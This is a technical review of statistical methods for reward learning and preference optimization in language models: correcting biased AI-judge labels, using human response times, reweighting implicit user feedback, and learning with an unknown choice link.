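Even so, the method worked in Pham and colleagues' tests, which used small learning rates and short training runs. With 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from a vision-language model, the larger of two image generators trained with the correction scored 22.83 on PickScore, an automated measure of human preference. Treating the vision-language model's labels as human gave 22.61, and using 5,000 human labels gave 22.84. The model's labels matched people's on 83% of those pairs. On a second dataset, where they matched on 93%, the correction added only 0.03. About 20 human raters preferred the corrected model's images to those of the model trained on mixed labels, by 54.1% to 45.9% excluding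 ties. The correction helped least when the image model supplied its own labels, which Pham and colleagues attribute to using the same human labels to train the labeller and to correct it.

### Accepting some bias

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that unbiased corrections have a variance floor during training too. However many judge labels a developer adds, the variance of the corrected gradient stays above $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of human labels in the batch and $S$ is the part of the human-label gradient's variance that the judge's gradient can't explain. The floor disappears only if the two gradients vary in perfect proportion. In the win-rate example with 80% agreement, $S$ is 0.16, which corresponds to the ceiling of 312 labels.

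ABC-Align gets below the floor by giving the human labels a weight $a$ of less than one. This leaves a bias of $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the judge's own bias. With many judge labels, the weight that minimises mean squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

A large bias pushes the weight towards one and brings back the unbiased correction, while a small bias favours the judge.

Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the human labels for 1% of the pairs and simulated a judge by flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random. ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL, an unbiased correction, and 64% for human labels alone. Random flips are an easy case for ranking accuracy because they shrink the reward gap between two responses without changing which one ranks higher. For example, a response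 that people choose 90% of the time would appear to win 74% of the time, which halves the fitted reward gap.

They also used smaller reward models as judges, with human labels for 5% of the pairs:

| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Mixed labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
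| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the last row was an untrained network that agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align gained five points from its labels. Pham and colleagues also found that a labeller with 50% accuracy worked almost as well as one with 83%. Gains like these probably don't come from information about preferences. In ABC-Align, giving less weight to noisy human labels may act as regularisation, which a developer could get without a judge. ABC-Align's advantage over PP-SSL was smaller when Frankel and colleagues trained a whole model with DPO. With human labels for 5% of the pairs, ABC-Align reached 72% and PP-SSL reached 69%.

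The trade also gives up the main advantage of the unbiased methods, that the developer doesn't need to know how biased the judge is. Suppose the judge in the win-rate example is biased towards the new policy by 2 points. The best weight on the human labels is then about a third, which cuts the mean squared error to about a third of the best unbiased estimator's. But estimating this bias from the 200 human labels gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the developer can't tell a bias of 2 points from one of 6, for which the best weight would be above 0.8.

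## How can reward learning tolerate errors in first-stage models?

A comparison shows which response a person preferred, but not how strongly. Developers can also record how long the person took to choose, or what users of a deployed assistant do with its answers, such as voting on them or copying them. To learn a reward function from these records, a developer first has to estimate the average decision time for each pair of responses, or the chance that a user gives feedback. An error in this first-stage estimate can affect every score the reward model produces.

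### Response time and strength of preference

People tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this to reward learning through the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. In this model, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference. The person chooses one option when the total reaches $+a$ and the other when it reaches $-a$. The barrier $a$ is higher for more cautious people.

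Let $X$ stand for a prompt and its two responses, and $d_0(X)$ for the true reward difference. The choice $C$ is 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and $T$ is the decision time. With $a = 1$, the model implies

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid X] = \tanh d_0(X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T\mid X] = \frac{\tanh d_0(X)}{d_0(X)}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the identity behind the method:

$$d_0(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid X]}{\mathbb{E}[T\mid X]}.$$

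Taken alone, the choices still follow a Bradley-Terry model, but with probability $\sigma(2d_0)$, so a reward difference of 1 here corresponds to a difference of 2 on the usual scale.

Decision times help most when one response is much better than the other. The table shows how choices and decision times change as the difference in reward grows, with times scaled so that a choice between equally good responses takes 1 on average. The last two columns give the number of comparisons of a single pair needed to estimate its reward difference with a standard error of 0.1.

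| Reward difference | Better response chosen | Mean time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 10,100 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 551,000 | 500 |

As the reward difference grows from 1 to 3, the probability of choosing the better response rises by only 12 percentage points, while the mean response time falls by more than half. At a difference of 3, nearly half of all samples of 300 comparisons contain no vote for the worse response, which makes the estimate from choices alone infinite. Sawarni and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear rewards, the variance of the estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimator grows only polynomially.

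In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues combined choices with response times to learn linear rewards, using an algorithm that picks which pairs to ask about. Sawarni and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks and to comparisons collected without such an algorithm.

### The naive and orthogonal losses

An annotator usually sees a pair once, which gives one noisy time and not the mean $t_0(X) = \mathbb{E}[T\mid X]$. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model $\hat t(X)$ of the mean time. The obvious loss for a candidate reward difference $d$ is then

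$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{C - d(X)\,\hat t(X)\}^2\big].$$

For a flexible reward model, the minimum is at $\mathbb{E}[C\mid X]/\hat t(X)$, so any error in $\hat t$ causes an error in the estimated reward. If the true difference is 3 and $\hat t$ is 0.40 instead of 0.33, the estimate is 2.49.

The orthogonal loss adds a correction that uses the recorded time and a rough preliminary estimate $\tilde d$ of the reward difference, which could come from ordinary logistic regression on the choices:

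$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{C - (T - \hat t(X))\,\tilde d(X) - d(X)\,\hat t(X)\}^2\big].$$

Neyman orthogonality requires that small errors in $\tilde d$ and $\hat t$ leave the gradient with respect to $d$ unchanged at first order. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient in a direction $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,\hat t\,\{C - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde d - d\,\hat t\}\big].$$

Now set everything to its true value and disturb one first-stage model at a time by a small multiple of an arbitrary function $k$.

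- Disturbing $\tilde d$ changes the gradient at the rate $-\mathbb{E}[h\,k\,t_0\,(T - t_0)]$. This is zero because $T$ averages $t_0$ for each pair.
- Disturbing $\hat t$ changes it at the rate $\mathbb{E}[h\,k\,(C - T d_0)]$. The identity makes this zero as well, since $C$ and $T d_0$ have the same mean.

With the naive loss, the same disturbance to $\hat t$ gives $-\mathbb{E}[h\,k\,d_0\,t_0]$, which is generally not zero.

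For a flexible reward model, the remaining error has a simple exact form:

$$d(X) - d_0(X) = \frac{\{\hat t(X) - t_0(X)\}\,\{\tilde d(X) - d_0(X)\}}{\hat t(X)}.$$

The loss is orthogonal, and it is also doubly robust because the error is zero if either first-stage model is correct. In the example, using a preliminary estimate of 2 changes the naive estimate of 2.49 to 2.83.

Sawarni and colleagues' result for linear rewards requires the error in $\hat t$ to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the product of the two first-stage errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The exact formula suggests that only the condition on the product is essential. A developer can also skip the separate time model and set $\hat t = \tanh(\tilde d)/\tilde d$, which keeps the loss orthogonal, but then both first-stage errors come from $\tilde d$, and nothing protects against a badly wrong $\tilde d$. For example,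 a preliminary estimate of 2 implies a mean time of 0.48 and gives a corrected estimate of 2.69.

For neural networks and other flexible model classes, they prove a bound on the reward error in which first-stage errors enter at roughly second order. The bound's constants grow with the largest possible reward difference. They also cap very long decision times in the proof, because an annotator who walks away mid-comparison could otherwise have unlimited influence.

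### A loss without a first stage

If the drift-diffusion model is right, a developer can avoid the first stage altogether by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\,T\,d(X)^2 - C\,d(X)\big].$$

For each pair, this loss is minimized at the true reward difference, $\mathbb{E}[C\mid X]/\mathbb{E}[T\mid X]$, and it needs only the recorded times. It is also the negative log-likelihood of the drift-diffusion model, apart from terms that don't involve $d$, so no regular estimator does better in large samples. Suppose the reward has one unknown coefficient, half the pairs have a difference of 1 and the rest have a difference of 3. To match the precision this loss gives with 1,000 comparisons, the orthogonal loss requires about 1,170 and estimation from choices alone requires about 7,360.

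Most of the advantage in this example comes from recording the times. Orthogonality corrects a weakness that the naive loss has because it includes $\hat t$. Sawarni and colleagues compare only the logistic, naive and orthogonal losses, so their experiments don't show whether the orthogonal loss has any advantage over plain maximum likelihood.

### Experiments with simulated times

Sawarni and colleagues ran one set of experiments with random three-layer neural networks as the true reward and 2,000 training pairs. They treated the barrier as unknown, so the reward could be learned only up to scale, and used a version of the orthogonal loss designed for that case. Regret is the reward lost on new pairs by picking the option with the higher estimated reward.

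| Barrier | Measure | Logistic loss | Naive loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | squared error | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | squared error | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 1.5 | regret | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | squared error | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Orthogonality clearly improved the estimated rewards, especially with high barriers, where choices are nearly deterministic, but it improved decisions much less. At a barrier of 2.5, adding response times through the naive loss cut regret by 16%, and orthogonality cut the remaining regret by 3%. A developer who only wants to rank responses therefore gains little from the correction, but one who uses the reward in a KL-penalised objective also needs to know how large the reward differences are.

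The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images with text prompts. Sawarni and colleagues used PickScore, an existing preference model, as the true reward. They trained a network on numerical representations of the prompts and images, and training with the orthogonal loss again gave the lowest squared error and regret. But they simulated the choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model here too, so the identity was true by construction. The experiments show that the loss works when people behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people behave that way.

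### Why text is harder

The recorded time also includes a delay before the decision begins, while the person takes in the options. Researchers often treat this delay as constant for images, but for text it depends on what the person has to read. People may also start forming a preference before they finish reading.

Sawarni and colleagues state that an error in this delay has only a second-order effect on the reward. This doesn't seem right if the same error affects both the recorded times and the model fitted to them. The term $T - \hat t$ then averages zero and corrects nothing, so the estimate converges to mean choice divided by the wrong mean time. With a true difference of 3, leaving 0.1 units of reading time in the data gives an estimate of 2.30, and leaving 0.05 gives 2.61. Halving the error roughly halves its effect, so the effect is first-order.

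Such errors could easily reverse the order of preference strengths. A leftover delay of 0.7 makes a true difference of 3 look like 0.96, slightly less than a difference of 1 without a delay. If people need ten seconds on average to choose between two equally preferred answers, 0.7 units is seven seconds, or about 30 words at normal reading speed. The time someone takes to read two long answers can easily differ from the prediction by that much.

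People also differ in caution, which the model represents by the barrier $a$. The ratio of mean choice to mean time equals $d_0/a$, so someone with twice the barrier appears to have half the preference. Sawarni and colleagues assume that one reward function describes everyone and that the features capture any differences between users. They suggest extending the loss to DPO by replacing the reward difference with a log ratio of policies, but leave this for future work. The method doesn't help with the many comparisons that AI judges now supply, because those comparisons have no human decision times.

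### When users choose whether to give feedback

Deployed assistants collect feedback at almost no cost, but only from users who decide to give it. Suppose a user who likes an answer can vote it up, and one who dislikes it can vote it down. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the user voted on answer $i$ and 0 otherwise. The propensity to respond is

$$e(x,y) = P(o = 1 \mid x, y).$$

Let $\ell_i$ be the reward model's loss on answer $i$, which the developer can compute only if the user voted. The developer would like to minimise the average of $\ell_i$ over all $N$ answers. Averaging over the answers with votes gives too much weight to the kinds that attract votes. Since $o_i$ equals 1 with probability $e_i$, dividing by $e_i$ restores the right weight on average, which gives the inverse-propensity loss:

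$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{o_i\,\ell_i}{\hat e_i}.$$

The doubly robust loss also uses a predicted loss $\hat\ell_i$ for every answer, computed from a model of how users would vote:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat\ell_i + \frac{o_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\ell_i)}{\hat e_i}\Big].$$

As with the value of a policy, the bias is the average of a product of two errors, which here is $(e_i/\hat e_i - 1)(\ell_i - \hat\ell_i)$.

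For example, suppose a reward model looks only at formatting, so it gives every bulleted answer the same score. Half of the bulleted answers are about code and half are casual chat. Users would approve of 80% of the code answers and 40% of the chat answers, for an average of 60%. But they vote on 20% of the code answers and only 5% of the chat answers, so 72% of the votes are approvals. Either correct propensities or a correct model of the votes would bring the estimate back to 60%. If the developer assumes a propensity of 12.5% for every answer and the vote model predicts 50% approval for chat instead of 40%, the doubly robust estimate is 63%.

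A more flexible reward model wouldn't need the correction in this case. If it could distinguish code from chat, it would learn the 80% and 40% rates from the votes alone, because the votes are representative within each kind of answer even though the mix of the two kinds is not. Reweighting changes what a reward model converges to only when the model can't represent the true preferences.

Propensity weighting can fail if users' chance of voting on the same answer depends on their opinion of it. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with film ratings. In the most selective version, users report 40% of their five-star opinions, 16% of their four-star opinions, 6.4% of their three-star opinions and 2.6% of their one- and two-star opinions. If true opinions were spread evenly over the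 five levels, the average reported rating would be 4.3 instead of 3. A flexible rating model would learn inflated ratings from this data. A propensity model that uses only the user and the film can't fix this, because the correct weight depends on an opinion that the developer sees only when the user reports it. User traits that the developer doesn't measure can cause the same problem, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists such confounding among the persistent challenges of preference learning.

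Zheng and colleagues also show that a better-calibrated propensity model can leave more bias. On the film data, a method designed for calibration had a calibration error of 0.221, against 0.225 for a method designed to reduce bias, but it left 34% more bias. Their own method trains the propensity model against an adversary that searches for the most damaging weighted combination of the model's errors. They tested it on recommender systems, not language models.

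Low propensities also make the doubly robust loss hard to train on, because with cross-entropy it produces targets outside the range from 0 to 1, as corrections for AI judges can. If the predicted chance of approval is 0.5 and the propensity is 5%, an upvote becomes a target of 10.5. A developer can buy more human labels to correct an AI judge, but the number of votes depends on users.

### Randomising who reads what

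An earlier method avoids estimating a propensity by using randomised data. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) fine-tune a model on texts with numerical outcomes, such as ratings, instead of comparisons. They point out that what readers choose to read can be related to how they respond. For instance, people who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to favour hateful text.

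Crowdsourced datasets avoid this because the platform assigns texts to readers at random. Lin and colleagues' first method, causal preference optimization (CPO), weights each outcome by the policy's probability of the text divided by the probability that the experiment assigned it. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\big\{R_i - \hat r(y_i)\big\} + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\pi(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde y_j),$$

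where $R_i$ is the outcome, $\mu$ is the assignment distribution and $\hat r$ is a model of the outcome. The texts $\tilde y_j$ come from a fixed language model $\pi_0$. DR-CPO can therefore generate them once and reweight them as the policy changes, while DRPO has to sample new responses throughout training.

The estimate of a policy's value is unbiased if either $\mu$ or the outcome model $\hat r$ is correct. Lin and colleagues argue that because the experimenter knows $\mu$, the outcome model can safely learn from larger, confounded datasets. The randomised data then correct its bias, much as human labels correct an AI judge. DR-CPO has lower variance than CPO if the outcome model predicts reasonably well and $m$ is much larger than $n$. Lin and colleagues report that both methods outperformed their baselines and that DR-CPO still performed well under difficult confounding.

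The proof of this guarantee also requires the policy to give no probability to any text that the experiment couldn't have assigned. In Lin and colleagues' example, the experiment assigns each text in a corpus of $n$ texts with known probability $1/n$. A language model can write texts outside any corpus, and for those the estimate depends entirely on $\hat r$. Lin and colleagues think the requirement is unlikely to matter in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune the model on similar text first. They also note that replacing the known probabilities with estimates from a model can work better. But then $\mu$ is no longer known exactly, and the guarantee again depends on one of two estimated models being right.

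### CausalRM and ImplicitRM

Two reward-learning methods from 2026, both led by Hao Wang, use feedback from ordinary use without random assignment. The first, *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), addresses two problems with clicks, copies and upvotes: users make mistakes, and they respond more often when they feel strongly. The abstract describes a loss that models the mistakes and reweights each example by the propensity to respond. It mentions no outcome model that would make the method doubly robust, so CausalRM as described there needs correct propensities.

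Modelling voting mistakes adds another quantity to estimate in the first stage. Suppose 10% of users press the wrong button, whichever way they meant to vote. An answer that 80% of users like then gets 74% upvotes. A developer can recover the 80% only by knowing the error rate, which even a perfect propensity model wouldn't provide.

CausalRM's reported gains are 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of how safely a model handles harmful requests. If these are relative gains in a score with a maximum of 1, the baseline scored at most 0.67 on WildGuardMix, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline.

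Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose ImplicitRM for a harder case, in which the data contain no confirmed dislikes. They assume that a user who copies an answer liked it. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it, as often happens in casual conversation.

ImplicitRM uses one network to estimate the chance $\hat m$ that a user likes an answer, and another to estimate the chance $\hat e$ that the user would copy an answer they like. For each uncopied answer, it computes how likely the user is to have liked it anyway:

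$$\frac{\hat m\,(1-\hat e)}{1 - \hat m\,\hat e}.$$

It then trains $\hat m$ with this probability as the label, instead of 0, and updates $\hat e$ in a similar way. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. That generally requires both networks to be correct, so ImplicitRM isn't doubly robust, and it isn't a reweighting method either.

The condition is also close to circular. Suppose users copy 18% of a certain kind of answer. They might like 60% of these answers and copy 30% of the ones they like, or like 30% and copy 60% of those. The logs would be the same in both cases. If ImplicitRM starts from the first explanation, it gives uncopied answers a label of 0.51, so the average label is $0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.51 = 0.60$, which matches the starting estimate. Starting from the second explanation returns 30% in the same way. The two networks are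 interchangeable in the objective, so the objective doesn't even determine which one learns liking and which learns copying.

No other estimator can be doubly robust with copies alone. Suppose a developer supplies a copying rate of 30% and a liking rate of 30%. If users like 60% of the answers, the copying rate is right, and a doubly robust estimator must return 60%. If they like 30%, the liking rate is right, and the estimator must return 30%. But the data and both models are identical in the two cases, so the estimator will return the same value in both. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as explicit votes from a random sample of users.

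### How ImplicitRM performed

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated copies of three datasets with explicit ratings. They trained small networks on top of a frozen language model and compared the predictions with the true ratings, reduced to liked or disliked. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
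| Treat uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| SelectMix | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The ordinary doubly robust loss did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Computing it requires knowing which users responded, so Wang and colleagues adapted it by treating uncopied answers as dislikes. Double robustness protects against errors in the propensity or the predicted loss, but not against false labels. The stabilised version, which limits the damage from small propensities, did better throughout, so unstable weights were probably part of the problem too. SelectMix, a method for noisy labels that uses no propensities, came closer to ImplicitRM and had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

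The simulation doesn't seem to include the selection problem that motivated the method. In Wang and colleagues' example, users copy factual answers much more often than conversational ones. But in the simulation, they made the chance of acting depend only on the true label, then hid or revealed liked answers at random to reach a chosen share, so every liked answer had the same chance of a recorded copy, whatever its subject. With a constant chance, treating uncopied answers as disliked lowers all the predicted approval rates by the same factor but should leave their ranking intact. $R^2$ still penalises the error in level.

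When Wang and colleagues also froze the copying network, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that propensities vary between answers. But a frozen network could also do badly just because its average output is wrong. Comparing it with a single fitted constant would distinguish the two explanations.

Policies trained with the improved reward models also gave a higher share of answers judged safe. Wang and colleagues used several of the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 20 steps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, the share of safe answers was 84% with a reward model that treated uncopied answers as disliked, 88% with a stabilised doubly robust model, 90% with SelectMix and 93% with ImplicitRM. The judge counted every refusal as safe and the benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so a policy that refused everything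 would have scored 100%.

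## What if the link between reward and choice is unknown?

Reward modelling and DPO usually assume that a logistic link turns a reward difference into a choice probability. If the true link has another shape, the learned rewards are wrong even with unlimited data and perfectly recorded choices. Semiparametric preference optimization (SPO), which Nathan Kallus proposed in December 2025, also assumes that choices depend on a reward difference, but it requires only that the link be increasing.

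### What a wrong link does to the rewards

Kallus tests the method on simulated choices with the link

$$\Psi(u) = 0.5\,\sigma\big(4(u-1.5)\big) + 0.5\,\sigma\big(4(u+1.5)\big),$$

where $u$ is the reward difference. Judges would choose this way if half of them strongly favoured the first answer on the screen and the other half strongly favoured the second, each by the equivalent of 1.5 units of reward. Without those habits the link would be the plain logistic $\sigma(4u)$.

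At a reward difference of 0.5, the two terms are $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$ and $\sigma(8) \approx 1$, so judges choose the better response 51% of the time. The plain link would give 88%. A developer who assumes the plain link and observes 51% infers a difference of about 0.009.

| True difference | Better response chosen | Difference inferred with the plain link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.009 |
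| 1 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.67 |

The inferred differences are too small by varying factors, so the developer can't fix the problem by changing the KL penalty. A true difference of 2 is four times a true difference of 0.5, but the developer infers that it is 78 times as large.

Assuming the wrong link can reverse a ranking. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 2 (A), 1.5 (B), 1 (C) and 0 (D), and the dataset compares only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Judges choose A over C and C over D 56% of the time, and B over D 75% of the time. DPO adds up the inferred differences and places A $0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12$ above D but B 0.27 above D, so it ranks B above A. Adding comparisons of A with D, which A wins 94% of the time, may not correct the ranking. If they are a quarter as common as each of the other three kinds, DPO still ranks B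 above A, however much data there is. Under any increasing link, A must have a higher reward than B, because A beats D more often than B does.

The log-odds in this example fail the triangle condition for a Bradley-Terry model. From A to C, C to D and back to A, they sum to $0.24 + 0.24 - 2.76 = -2.28$ instead of zero. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples of responses and call the result the triangle-curl. Under boundedness assumptions, they prove that DPO's excess loss is at least a positive constant times the triangle-curl, whatever the size of the network. A reward can still explain the choices when the curl is non-zero, as one does here with a different link.

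Even an unknown link rules out some patterns of choice. Preferences can't be cyclic, and if judges choose A over C and C over D 73% of the time each, they must choose A over D at least that often. The same reward difference must also give the same choice probability for every prompt. If judges are more careful about code than about casual chat, a single link can't describe both, and the model will overstate the differences in quality between code answers.

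### From preference data to a single-index model

Kallus looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\kappa$. The solution has the same form as in DPO, with $\beta$ chosen so that the average divergence equals $\kappa$. The log ratio of the best policy to the reference policy therefore equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a function of the prompt that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The theory also covers other measures of divergence.

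For any policy $\pi$, define the score of a pair as

$$t_\pi(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If the policy class is realizable, meaning that it contains the best policy $\pi^*$, then some policy in the class satisfies

$$P(z=1\mid x,y_1,y_2) = \Psi^*\big(t_{\pi^*}(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

for an unknown increasing function $\Psi^*$. The prompt and the two responses may run to thousands of words, but they affect the choice only through one number.

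Econometricians call this a single-index model. In the classical version, the index is a weighted sum of a few variables, such as income and age, and the aim is to estimate the weights. *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models* (Ichimura, 1991) gives an estimator of the weights whose error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In SPO the index comes from a neural network. Its individual weights have no useful meaning, and the data may not determine them, so Kallus measures the error in the policy rather than in the weights.

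### Why the scale is lost, and how a divergence budget restores it

Ichimura's estimator recovers the weights only up to a multiplicative constant, and SPO has the same limit. Doubling every score and making the link twice as wide leaves every choice probability unchanged. The data can therefore show that one reward difference is three times another, but not how much the policy should change. DPO gets the scale from its logistic link and its chosen $\beta$.

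SPO gets it from the budget. After training a policy $\pi$, the developer considers the family

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and picks the $\beta$ at which the average KL divergence is $\kappa$. If the scores had come out twice as large, $\beta$ would double too, and the final policy would be the same. Take a single prompt for which the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, and suppose the data show that B is better. With a budget of 0.2, the final policy produces B 48% of the time, whatever the original scores were.

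This step uses only prompts, with no preference labels, and Kallus proves that its error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ prompts. Sampling from $\pi_\beta$ exactly is impractical for a language model, so Kallus approximates it by mixing the logits of the reference and trained models at each token. Generating text this way requires running both models.

If the comparisons are varied enough, only the scale of the reward is lost. Suppose the dataset in the example with four responses has no comparisons of A with D. The data then show that judges choose the better response 56% of the time at one difference in reward and 75% of the time at a larger one. They don't show whether two of the smaller differences add up to more than the larger one, so the ranking of A and B is unknown. DPO still ranks them, using its assumed link, and gets the order wrong. According to Kallus, this problem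 doesn't arise if the data cover triples of responses in which all three pairs can occur, with a wide enough range of scores. Many datasets contain only one pair per prompt, so in practice the network has to combine evidence from different prompts.

### Profiling the link

The first learner, PSPO, treats the link as one more thing to fit. For each candidate policy it finds the increasing link that makes the observed choices most likely, and it selects the policy for which this best likelihood is highest:

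$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\Psi\ \text{increasing}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[z_i\log\Psi(t_i) + (1-z_i)\log\{1-\Psi(t_i)\}\Big], \qquad t_i = t_\pi(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2}).$$

Statisticians call the inner step profiling. Stephen Cosslett introduced this estimator for binary choices in 1983.

For a fixed policy, the best link is easy to find. PSPO sorts the comparisons by score and, wherever the labels decrease, replaces neighbouring labels with their average until the sequence no longer decreases. If the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. PSPO alternates between this step and gradient updates of the policy. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes the same alternation for ordinary paired comparisons, with one strength per player in place of a policy.

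Updating the policy is harder because the gradient of the profiled likelihood is zero almost everywhere. The fitted probabilities depend only on the order of the scores, so the likelihood stays constant under small changes to the policy and jumps when two scores swap places. Kallus proves that the best policy under this objective converges to $\pi^*$ as the data grow, but doesn't give a rate of convergence.

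### Orthogonalising the link

The second learner, OSPO, replaces the best-fitting increasing link with a regression. For each policy, let

$$g_\pi(u) = P(z = 1 \mid t_\pi = u)$$

be the share of pairs with score $u$ in which judges chose the first response. OSPO estimates this function by kernel regression, which averages the labels of comparisons with similar scores, leaving out the comparison whose probability it is predicting. It then maximises

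$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[z_i\log\hat g_\pi(t_i) + (1-z_i)\log\{1-\hat g_\pi(t_i)\}\Big].$$

At the best policy, $g_\pi$ is the true link. At other policies it is only a conditional probability and need not even be increasing.

The method comes from Spady and Klein (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, who proved that their estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound. Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, had derived lower bounds on the variance of estimators that assume no particular error distribution. Kallus describes OSPO as behaving as though the link were known, but in the classical model, leaving the link unknown can raise the variance bound above the one for a known link. Kallus's theorem for OSPO is about how fast the policy's error shrinks and doesn't establish efficiency.

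Leaving out constants and a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, the theorem bounds the policy's error by

$$\varrho_n + \sup_{\pi}\,\|\hat g_\pi - g_\pi\|^2.$$

Here $\varrho_n$ depends on how complex the policy class is, and is about $1/\sqrt n$ for simple classes. The error in estimating the link enters only as a square. With 10,000 comparisons, kernel regression on a single score has an error of roughly $n^{-1/3} \approx 0.05$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Its square is about 0.002, well below $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$.

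The square comes from the shape of the likelihood. If judges choose the first response 75% of the time at some score, the expected log-likelihood is highest when the plugged-in probability is also 75%. Using 70% lowers it by 0.0062 and using 72.5% lowers it by 0.0016, so halving the error cuts the drop to about a quarter. But the objective is also flat around the best policy, so even a small distortion could move its peak a long way. The theorem therefore also assumes that similar policies have similar link errors. These errors then lower the objective by nearly the same amount for every policy close to the best one, so the peak hardly moves.

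OSPO is orthogonal but not doubly robust, because the link regression is its only nuisance model. A kernel regression that always averages over too wide a range of scores would leave a lasting error in the policy.

OSPO also has trouble telling good policies from bad ones, because a policy that favours the worse response in every pair fits the choices as well as the best policy does if the link is decreasing. Spady and Klein ruled this out by assumption. Kallus instead checks after training whether responses with higher scores win more often, and reverses all the scores if they don't.

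In *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025) report that researchers have found the classical estimator very difficult to implement and unreliable in small samples. They propose a simplified version that is easier to compute and more stable.

### Ranking pairs of pairs

RSPO, the third learner, doesn't estimate a link. It builds on the maximum rank correlation estimator that Aaron Han proposed in 1987. Write $s_i$ for the score of the chosen response over the rejected one in comparison $i$. RSPO looks for the policy with the largest share of pairs of comparisons for which

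$$s_i + s_j > 0.$$

This version assumes a symmetric link, so swapping the two responses changes a probability $p$ to $1-p$. Kallus's theorem covers a version without this assumption.

Comparing pairs with each other shows how large the differences are. Suppose judges choose the better response 94% of the time in one pair and 56% of the time in another. The sum is informative when judges are right about one pair and wrong about the other. They are right about the first and wrong about the second 41% of the time, and the reverse happens 3% of the time. In the more common case, the sum is positive if the policy gives the first pair the larger difference, so RSPO learns that the first difference is larger.

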